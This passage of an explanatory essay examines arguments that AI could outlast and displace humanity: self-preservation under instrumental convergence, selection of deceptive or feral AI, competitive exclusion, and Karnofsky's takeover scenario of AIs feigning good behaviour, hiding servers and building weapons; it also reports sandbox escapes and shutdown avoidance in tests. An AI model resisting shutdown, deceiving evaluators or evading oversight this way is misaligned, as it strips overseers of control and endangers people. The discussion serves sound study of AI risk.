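If a is 1 and the delay is one year, the industry doubles every 15 months. If an AI made the machinery ten times as productive without shortening the delay, doubling would still take about five months. With the same productivity and no delay, it would take 25 days. An AI could shorten many delays by working around the clock, but concrete would still need time to harden, furnace linings to cure, and a new chip plant to reduce its share of faulty chips.

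Physics also sets a minimum energy for making a material from its natural ingredients. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice this minimum, so no intelligence could cut their energy use by much more than half. A power source takes time to generate as much energy as was used to build it. If this takes T years, the economy that depends on it can't double in less than about 0.69T years. Binder calculates that T is about 1.6 years for today's solar power when the whole supply chain is included, which gives a minimum doubling time of 13 months.

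Binder's thin panels would do far better. Even after allowing for batteries, power lines, factories and delays, he finds that this energy supply could double in between ten days and a month. Physics therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement. But this limit applies only to energy, and he thinks robots and chips could be slower because their supply chains are more complicated. Molecular machines would face the same limits on storing and transmitting power. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out energy production that doubles in several days.

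Intelligence can't grow without limit either. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, improvements in software, chip design and chip production should eventually level off, and progress could slow long before it reaches those limits.

A large industry would also be hard to hide, as Heninger pointed out. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that people could attack a conventional robot industry before it was finished. The essay's guess is that building one might take about a year, which seems very short given how long today's chip plants take to build. A molecular industry might be much harder to notice, which is why its possibility matters so much in arguments about a secret takeover.

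But being able to see the industry expand protects people only if they want to stop it. Binder thinks that regulation would slow the expansion, but that some country would allow it because doing so would make that country vastly richer within a few years.

### AI production supremacy

AI production supremacy is Cotra's term for the last stage of automation in everything needed to make and run AI, from chips to power plants. At that stage, removing the people would increase output. She compares it to chess, where a person teamed with a strong computer can do no better than play the moves it chooses. In production, people would also need food and take up the machines' time.

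Supremacy is a much higher standard than self-sufficiency, which Cotra already called "a pretty late milestone" in her discussion with Lee. Suppose people and machines together make a million AI chips a year. If the people vanished and the machines could still make 1,000 a year, along with everything else they needed, they would be barely self-sufficient. With chips that lasted six years on average, they could keep about 6,000 running. At supremacy, the machines alone would make more than a million a year and could keep more than six million running. The larger population could spread over many sites and rebuild after a disaster that would destroy the smaller one.

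Both cases require full closure, but supremacy also requires machines to be better than people at an extremely wide range of physical and scientific work, from mining to electrical engineering. Cotra therefore thinks such machines would be better at almost any physical task with a measurable result, such as launching a rocket or generating power. She thinks that once AIs can learn these skills quickly, the main task would be to deploy them in enough places and build enough machinery for them to control.

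## Whether a capable machine would act to survive

An AI that is able to survive a threat might not try to, even if it foresees the threat and has robots ready to deal with it. Premise 4 of the successor argument is that an advanced AI would use its abilities to persist. Some writers defend this premise by arguing that an AI with almost any goal would realise it had to keep existing to achieve that goal. Others argue that AI systems that happen to persist and spread will become more common, whether or not they have goals.

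### Why almost any goal might require survival

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers built them otherwise, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine?*. Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He holds that an intelligent machine could have any final goal, from curing cancer to making paperclips, but would probably still try to survive, keep its goals unchanged and gain resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the case for self-preservation as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine can't achieve its goal if it no longer exists.

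Applied to survival, the argument has five steps.

1. The AI has a goal that lasts into the future.
2. It can foresee how its actions affect that goal, including what would happen if it stopped running.
3. It expects to achieve more of the goal if it keeps running.
4. Protecting itself would not cost more than it gained.
5. It does whatever it expects to serve the goal best.

If every step holds, the AI will protect itself, even if it has no fear of death. But any step can fail. A thermostat fails at step 2 because it has no foresight. An AI that wants only to deliver a pint of milk passes step 3 until the milk arrives, after which it has no reason to keep existing.

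Step 4 is easy to overlook. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail.

The same is true of resisting shutdown. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of π. It has stored 100 million of them when its engineers decide to switch it off. If it escapes, it will calculate another billion. If it tries and fails, the engineers will erase what it has stored. With a 1 per cent chance of success, an attempt would gain 10 million digits on average and lose 99 million, so the AI should let the engineers switch it off. It should resist only if its chance of success is above about 9 per cent.

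This suggests that instrumental convergence is a better guide to very powerful AIs than to weak ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the thesis has some truth but probably doesn't predict much, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow warns against assuming that a superintelligence would see little downside to any action, since a downside is something the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what it wants. That is a fair point, but an agent's chance of success doesn't depend only on what it wants, and should rise with its abilities.

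### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires come from a random draw. The draw gives each way the world might turn out, W, a score D(W). No outcome has a higher expected score than any other, scores are as likely to be above the average as below it, and one score reveals nothing about the rest. Sia then chooses the act A with the highest expected score,

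Σ D(W) P_A(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does A.

If Sia's desires are random and Sia has only two options, with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If those options were to accept shutdown or resist it, Sia would be as likely to accept as to resist.

Later choices change this. Suppose Sia can keep its desires or let someone alter them, and will then choose between prizes *a* and *b*. With altered desires, it would choose *a*. It can end up with its old desires and *a*, its old desires and *b*, or new desires and *a*. If the scores for these outcomes all come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest score. Sia can reach two of the three only by keeping its desires, so if its desires are random, it will prefer to keep them two times out of three.

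The table applies the same kind of reasoning to more of Gallow's cases, with numbers added.

| Sia's choice | What random desires tend to favour | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown or resist it, with no later choices | Neither | 1/2 each |
| Keep or change its desires, then choose between two prizes | Keeping them | 2/3 |
| Take the first of ten prizes or wait for a later one | Waiting | 9/10 |
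| Stop at once or play up to five rounds of Russian roulette | Playing the first round | 5/6 |

In the roulette game, Sia has six possible plans, from playing no rounds to playing all five, and Gallow assumes that each is equally likely. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger. On that assumption, Sia would die in about a third of games. Gallow concludes that random desires favour choices that may lead to more choices, and that this is not the same as favouring survival.

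One critic objected that most of Gallow's analysis leaves out the central idea of instrumental convergence, getting into a better position to pursue a goal later. Gallow's own result can be used to support this objection. If shutdown led to one outcome and staying on let Sia choose among nine others, random desires would favour staying on nine times out of ten, just as they favour waiting for a later prize. The result is different in the roulette game only because the safe option ends the game. In real life, someone who refuses to play Russian roulette usually has many more choices ahead than someone who plays.

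Gallow answers that random desires also create a bias in the opposite direction, slightly favouring acts with predictable results. If an act could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, its expected score is an average of four random numbers, which varies only half as much as a single one, so it is less likely to be the highest score available. A plan to seize power would open up many later choices but leave a lot to chance. In a discussion with critics, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

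He also notes that a bias may be too weak to make an act likely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

A more basic problem is that nobody gives an AI its desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but admits that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it. Companies want AI for long projects, such as running a factory, and an AI with such a goal would have a reason to keep operating. But they also want AI that stops when told to, and they can train it to do that too. Whether an AI would act to survive then depends on what training produces, and Gallow ends by calling for more empirical work on this.

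### A goal can outlast the machine

The five steps give a machine a reason to survive only as a means to its goal. Suppose the engineers offer to shut down the π calculator for good and replace it with a machine that could calculate ten billion more digits, when the old one could calculate only one billion more. The new machine will do this only if it has the same goal, so the old one should accept if it thinks the chance of that is more than 10 per cent. If the engineers intend the new machine to write poetry instead, the old one has a reason to resist, because its replacement would not calculate π.

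An AI that had its own survival as an unconditional goal would refuse both offers. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word "selfish" for this kind of AI. Instrumental convergence instead predicts an AI that would give up its hardware, its code or even its existence if something else could achieve its goals better.

An AI might accept shutdown because it expects a successor to share its goals, or because it has secretly made sure that one will. Those goals would then persist through a series of machines, each with little interest in its own survival.

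Even the claim that a rational agent would protect its goals is in dispute. Gallow considers it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to pursue a goal that it has, but an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. One reply in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that people will probably build AIs that try to maximise something like

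E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

An advanced AI might act to maximize the expected total value of all future states of the world, judged by the values it has now. Such an AI would see a change in its values as a loss, because its future self would pursue what it now considers the wrong things. Three reasons have been offered for expecting AIs like this: people are roughly like this, nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't, and current AIs already seem a bit like this.

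If the reply is right, AIs will protect their goals because of how people built them, even if rationality alone doesn't require it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the further difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It argues that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

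### How long today's goals last

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that current AI lacks the kind of goals that would make it act to survive. In his view, an animal has drives that persist in every situation and a deep impulse to preserve itself, while a language model's goals are narrow and depend on the context. The model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up, do a small job and stop. It is hard to say what such a system would preserve.

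Readers of the essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals for much longer. One described an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader said the models stole credentials and kept moving their control software between public services over a weekend.

Evading detection in this way fits the five-step argument, and a weekend-long task is enough to motivate it even if the AI has no wish to live. But an AI that protects itself only until it finishes a task won't try to outlast humanity unless someone gives it an open-ended task, such as keeping a company profitable. The 27-hour tasks that METR measured are long for software but very short compared with the lifetime of a species.

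In some laboratory tests, current models have acted to avoid shutdown. This does not show that they value their own existence, because they may have been trying to finish a task or playing a part that the test suggested.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry attributes apparent deception and blackmail by language models to their training on human writing. A scenario about a rogue AI leads them to produce what a rogue AI would say, just as a romance novel leads them to declare their love. This is a reason not to infer hidden desires from such behaviour, but an AI that plays a rogue while connected to a computer network can still do real damage.

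### Selection without a plan

Selection could make AI systems persistent even if none of them reasoned about the future. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970:

- individuals differ from one another;
- offspring tend to resemble their parents;
- some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.

None of these conditions requires genes or living tissue, so machines can meet them too. An earlier section described how selection might act on the parts of self-maintaining machinery, but here it acts on whole AI systems.

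The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three conditions, since companies copy and adapt the systems that succeed. In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The two systems may behave identically most of the time, but the rival's AI has more options, so it will occasionally do better, and other companies will copy it.

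A small advantage is enough for one design to displace another over many generations. Suppose the less scrupulous design starts with 1 per cent of the market and spreads 5 per cent faster than the other in each generation. It will reach 50 per cent after about 94 generations and 99 per cent after about 188. Reaching 99 per cent would take almost 16 years with a new generation every month, or about six months with a new one every day. Hendrycks imagines AIs that eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

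He expects the winners to be selfish, by which he means they would put their own spread ahead of human interests. An AI is hard to switch off if it runs part of the power grid or persuades people to feel sorry for it. Such systems would stay in use longer than others and have more successors. Careful developers couldn't prevent this by building safe AI themselves, because less careful developers' systems would outcompete theirs.

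### Dogs, cats and chatbots

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are obedient and gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In the wild, selection tends to produce selfish animals because nobody chooses which ones breed. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition that covers both kinds of selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection in the wild.

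Some researchers think AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people decided to build GPT-5, tested it and released it. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild. Companies also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign AI systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection works best on small changes that pass from parent to offspring.

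Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. But the danger would then come from what the breeders or the army wanted.

Hendrycks replies that competition makes breeders careless. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Competition can reward safety when customers notice danger, as they do after a plane crash, but nobody may notice that an AI has begun to hide its mistakes. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than aircraft and can fail in many more ways, though they don't think this would favour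 selfishness.

Humans could lose some or all of their control over AI reproduction in several ways. The clearest is that AI systems could copy themselves without permission, with differences between the copies. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be a grave danger. Control can also be incomplete, as it is with house cats. Most choose their own mates, so biologists often describe cats as only partly domesticated. AI could reach a similar state if people approved each new system but left most of the choices to software.

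AI systems might also take over the design and selection of their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would still not be blind selection, because an intelligent AI would plan its own evolution. That may be true, but planned selection would offer people little protection. Dogs are gentle because their breeders wanted gentle dogs, and the traits of the successors would likewise depend on what the AIs selecting them wanted.

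Finally, an AI that understood the selection process might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection is circular. They add that for deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

### Evolvable AI

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI might soon begin to evolve outside human control. Their paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment.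 The two are close to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, respectively.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. Evolving AI could change faster than most living things. Bacteria sometimes pick up useful genes from one another. According to Stuff South Africa, the paper suggests that a language model could do something similar on purpose, by predicting what it needed to survive and copy itself, then finding the code and adding it.

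Simple programs have already evolved in Tierra, a simulated ecosystem where pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some have evolved into parasites, and others into parasites of those parasites, although nobody selected them for it. Tierra runs in isolation, so these programs can't spread to other computers.

The paper argues that some current AI research is getting closer to an ecosystem. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests whose scores largely decide which agents have offspring.

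They also think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Breeding cows for milk didn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which is what allows people to control other animals. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program knows nothing except chess, so it could hardly plan to avoid being switched off. The example shows that skill alone doesn't create a desire to survive, but it is weak evidence about an AI that understands what its operators are doing.

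The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. The paper compares them to an ecosystem, because no central authority decides which versions spread. Boudry compares them to medieval crops, which thousands of farmers bred without a common plan. He is right that the selection isn't blind, but some of the people modifying these models want them to evade filters or attack computers, and an AI modified for those purposes would be better prepared to survive without an owner.

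Once AI escaped, attempts to remove it could make it hardier, because the versions that survived each attempt would be those best at avoiding removal. Antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry agrees, and thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt down the feral ones. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. Feral AI might similarly keep some of its trained behavior, at least for a while.

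In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this is not yet evolution, but say it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. These experiments go further than those described earlier, which date from 2025 or before.

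They also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because breeders see how a system behaves but not how it works. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Boudry answers that for thousands of years people knew nothing about genes and still bred dogs successfully. But a dog breeder's mistake affected one litter at a time, whereas a company can release the same AI to millions of people at once.

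Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when breeding was turning into an ecosystem. They propose assessing whether an AI and the software around it can evolve, as well as testing for bias or dangerous abilities.

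### A model of AI that designs its successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide which ones to run. In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, and later mutations can reverse them. In Harris's model, design replaces mutation. Each program m proposes a successor n with a fixed probability Qₙₘ, and the two may have little in common. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, in which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

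People set each program's fitness, fₘ, by deciding how much computing power to give its successors. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum covers every program m.

Harris first shows that fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program designed a worse successor, people would have nothing better to choose. A program's long-term success depends on its whole line of descendants. If one program has a fitness of 3 but its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, then after ten generations the first line has grown to three times its original size and the second to 1,024 times.

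Harris's main theorem adds two assumptions. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself. He proves that average fitness then approaches the highest value the AIs' designs can reach.

For example, suppose the highest fitness is 2 and η is 10 per cent. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked copies, so their total grows by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.9 grow by a factor of 1.9, so they eventually outnumber all the unlocked programs.

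In Harris's model, almost the whole population eventually consists of programs that copy themselves exactly. Some of Hintze's tiny models evolved in the same direction by disabling their own mutations. Harris's model treats each program's choice of successor as a mechanical result of its code and the computer it runs on. It includes no desire for self-preservation, though the programs might appear to an observer to have one.

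The model can also explain how deception might spread. Suppose people reward an AI both for real ability and for seeming more able than it is. Its fitness is then

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from ability and f_D from deceiving the evaluators. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, an honest AI can reach 10 but a deceptive one can reach 13. Harris proves that, under the theorem's assumptions and if the two traits evolve independently, selection drives both to their maximum.

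This partly answers Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, because no AI has to be selfish at the start. Deception spreads because the evaluators reward it by mistake. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling people.

The model leaves out much that might matter in practice. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances, combine their code or respond to what people do. The theorem describes what happens eventually, but not how many generations it takes. It also allows for a rare bad program that causes a catastrophe while the average is still improving. Because people control the computing power throughout, the model describes breeding and can't show what would happen if AIs reproduced outside human control. Nor can it show how human and AI populations would affect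 each other, which the next section considers.

### Which argument needs an AI that wants something

The argument from reasoning applies only to an AI that wants something, although it doesn't have to want survival for its own sake. The argument from selection also covers an AI that wants nothing, since something can spread without wanting to, as a virus does.

A lasting goal and selection among copies could each make an AI hard to remove, and they call for different precautions. An AI with no goals beyond its current task would have no reason to protect itself after the task ends. But if it could make varied copies of itself, selection might still make its descendants very hard to remove. Strict control over copying would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop a single powerful AI with a lasting goal from resisting shutdown.

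## Whether the better survivor displaces the other

A giant tortoise often outlives its keeper without harming the keeper. A long-lasting machine would displace people only if the two competed for something people need and people couldn't keep enough of it. Premise 5 of the successor argument therefore depends on what humans and machines would compete for and whether people could defend their share.

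### When one population excludes another

Ecologists describe such contests with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed in the 1920s. Let H be the number of people and A the amount of AI, each as a share of the most that the environment could support if the other were absent (its carrying capacity). Both carrying capacities are then 1, and the populations grow according to

dH/dt = r₁H(1 − H − aA)

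dA/dt = r₂A(1 − A − bH)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates of people and AI when there is plenty of room. The number a measures how strongly AI holds back human growth, and b measures how strongly people hold back AI growth.

If a and b are both 0.5, both populations persist, and each settles at two-thirds of its carrying capacity, where 1 − 2/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 is zero and growth stops. If a rises to 1.2 while b stays at 0.5, humans die out. AI can still grow when humans are at their carrying capacity, because 1 − 0.5 is positive. Once AI reaches its own carrying capacity, the human growth rate is r₁(1 − H − 1.2), which is negative however few humans are left.

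| Effect of AI on people (a) | Effect of people on AI (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both persist |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | People vanish |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | AI vanishes |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | One vanishes, usually the one that started with fewer |

Nobody has measured a or b for people and AI, so these numbers only illustrate how exclusion works. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives the general condition for stable coexistence. When carrying capacities are equal, the condition is that a and b are both below 1. The book also states Gause's 1934 principle of competitive exclusion, that two species can't coexist stably if they occupy the same niche, meaning they live on the same things in the same way.

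Growth rates don't appear in the condition. A population that multiplies a thousand times faster reaches the final state sooner, but when a and b are both below 1, it still doesn't displace the other. The size of the population the environment can support matters much more. If better technology let the environment support four times as much AI, each unit of AI would need only a quarter of the effect on people, 0.3 instead of 1.2, for them to die out.

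Exclusion can also be very slow. If people can increase by at most 1 per cent a year, the last of them in the example would decline by 0.2 per cent a year, halving about every 350 years. Conditions could change a lot in that time, and *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) explains that coexistence is possible when the environment changes about as fast as exclusion proceeds. In its simulations, set-ups that differed only in their random seeds produced everything from exclusion within one season to coexistence for more than a million generations.

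### What people and machines both need

The effects in the equations depend on how much the two populations' needs overlap. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) bases the model on red and grey squirrels, and notes that the effects can be weaker for populations that share only some of their food. People and machines share no food. People need fresh water, oxygen and edible plants, while machines need pure silicon, metals and electricity, and can work in deserts or in space.

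They do both need energy and places to collect it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, since a human body runs on about 100 watts. This is a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the earth, but people depend on crops to turn sunlight into food, and crops do so inefficiently.

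A good maize field yields about half a watt of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, so feeding one person on maize alone takes about 200 square metres. Solar panels on the same plot might generate 4,000 watts, enough to run five high-end AI chips. In an open market for land, the person would have to outbid whoever wanted to use the plot to run the chips.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could kill almost everyone without anyone intending it. In one scenario, robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that is harmless to machines increases. People protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to change anything, and most of them starve.

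The story shows what competitive exclusion might look like in an economy, but it could happen only if people first lost their political power. Until then, they can forbid anyone to build on farmland, however much the machines offer for it. Landowners could also charge a high rent and buy food from elsewhere. People who own nothing would be in danger much sooner.

Heat is another possible limit. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, while the earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines doubled that energy use ten times, using nuclear reactors or power beamed from space, they would add about 17 per cent to the heat the planet must shed. This would warm it by about 10°C, before any further effects on ice and clouds. Ten doublings would take a decade at one a year. Machines could probably tolerate the extra heat better than crops. Solar panels on the ground would cause much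 less warming, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have heated the ground anyway.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems with only human-level abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Most arguments that AI could defeat humanity assume it would be far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky considers only whether AI systems could win if they tried, not why they would want to.

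His calculation uses Cotra's estimates of the computing needed to train a human-level AI and to run one. Training takes far more, so whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could work day and night, so 300 million of them would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people on 40-hour weeks. They could use their earnings to rent more computers and run more copies.

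Karnofsky argues that AIs could avoid being switched off by behaving well until they had somewhere safe to operate. They might get human allies to rent property for them, through payment or deception, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. They could then earn money, develop weapons and build robots there. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and people can still go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning.

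Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to cooperate against people.

His argument depends heavily on this assumption. If half of the AIs sided with people, the two groups of AIs would largely offset each other. Copies of one model might cooperate easily because they have the same goals, but systems from rival companies could have very different ones. Cotra thinks the AIs could win while they still needed people for physical work. In that case, they would dominate people without displacing them, at least at first.

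### Trade and the living wage

The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out any benefit that one population brings to the other. Economists have reason to expect such benefits even if AI is better than people at everything, because two parties can both gain if each concentrates on what it is relatively best at (the principle of comparative advantage).

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes ten hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia can make all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each country has what it wants. Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania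 five, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

The economics writer Noah Smith applies this to AI. He argues that because the amount of AI will always be limited, it may be worth paying people well for work that would otherwise take AI away from something more valuable. He makes an exception where AI and people compete for energy, because starving people to run more AI might then be profitable.

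Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes the weaker party will continue to exist. It implies that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but Freedonia might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. The principle also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

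The maize plot shows how this could happen. If a person's work is worth as much as one chip's, an AI gains one chip's worth of work by trading with that person, and five chips' worth by taking the land and covering it with solar panels. An AI that cared only about output would take the land if nothing stopped it.

Laws might keep advanced AIs from displacing humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as companies can. Each AI could then expect to trade profitably with people again and again, and they argue that both sides would gain far more from this trade than from war. But their argument leaves out the most capable AIs, which might not need anything from people or have any reason to fear them.

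Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when this kind of protection ends. In the model, people and an AI that doesn't care about them bargain over one unit of resources. People need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI. Without their cooperation, the AI could still achieve a fraction θ of its full output, and they could make it lose a further fraction γ by fighting. The AI will accept an arrangement that leaves people better off than before only if

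x < 1 − θ + γ

For example, suppose people need 20 per cent of the resources. If the AI could achieve 70 per cent of its output without them, their cooperation would be worth 30 per cent, and a deal that meets their needs would be possible. If it could achieve 90 per cent, their cooperation would be worth only 10 per cent, so they would also need to be able to make it lose more than 10 per cent in a conflict. An AI that needed no one would leave them 20 per cent only if it would lose more than that by fighting them.

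This condition doesn't directly include the AI's ability, so a much more capable AI could remain a good trading partner if it stayed equally dependent on people. Mohseni assumes it wouldn't, because a more capable AI would need people less and a given amount of damage would matter less to it. That is plausible but not inevitable. Lee expects companies to leave people the last awkward tasks, and if so, some dependence could persist for a long time.

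An AI that depends on people might still treat them badly. If it has enough bargaining power, it only has to give them enough to keep them working, which may be less than they had before. And if several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another. Control of chip production might therefore protect the people who have it but do little for everyone else.

### Fighting, avoiding and leaving

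War is usually wasteful for both sides, which gives them a reason to settle even if their goals are very different. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model to AIs about as powerful as humanity. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each side at least 41.

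Goldstein thinks three problems could prevent such a deal:

- **The sides may disagree about who would win.** If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, it will expect 70 from a war and demand at least that much. People who still think the odds are even will demand 40, and there isn't enough for both.
- **The AI may be getting stronger.** If its chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year, people can expect a share of no more than 20 then. They might prefer to fight now, unless the AI could make a promise that would still bind it later.
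- **The sides may lack shared limits.** Human armies can agree to spare cities and civilians or to stop at a border. An AI may have none of these, which makes such agreements harder to reach.

Mohseni adds that if people would halt any AI they found to be very capable, even a well-meaning AI would have a reason to hide its abilities, which makes the first problem worse. Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and giving AIs a part in democratic politics. He doesn't apply the model to AIs far stronger than people, because as the gap widens, the stronger side loses less in a conflict and has less reason to bargain.

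An AI that was better at surviving than humans might still prefer to leave them alone. Many species that could harm each other mostly don't. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People and jellyfish are dangerous to each other, but people find it easier to swim somewhere else than to exterminate jellyfish. A more capable AI could find it easier to attack people, but also easier to cooperate with or avoid them.

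These examples are less reassuring than they look, because people have never wanted the places where most jellyfish live. Many forest animals have lost their habitat to farms, although the farmers had nothing against them. Anyone looking for examples of peaceful coexistence can also easily overlook the species that people have already wiped out. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching human resources would leave people no worse off. But an AI that wanted those resources could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

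Machines might not need to displace humans if they can expand into space, which contains far more energy and material than the earth does. Moravec and Rees both expected machines to do best there. Yudkowsky replies that having plenty of resources isn't a reason to give any away. A superintelligence might surround the sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't give unless he wanted to.

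Yudkowsky's argument requires only one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. Companies might build modest AIs that stop at a few gigawatts, but he expects the companies to keep building more ambitious ones because those would be more profitable. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working successor to do things for it.

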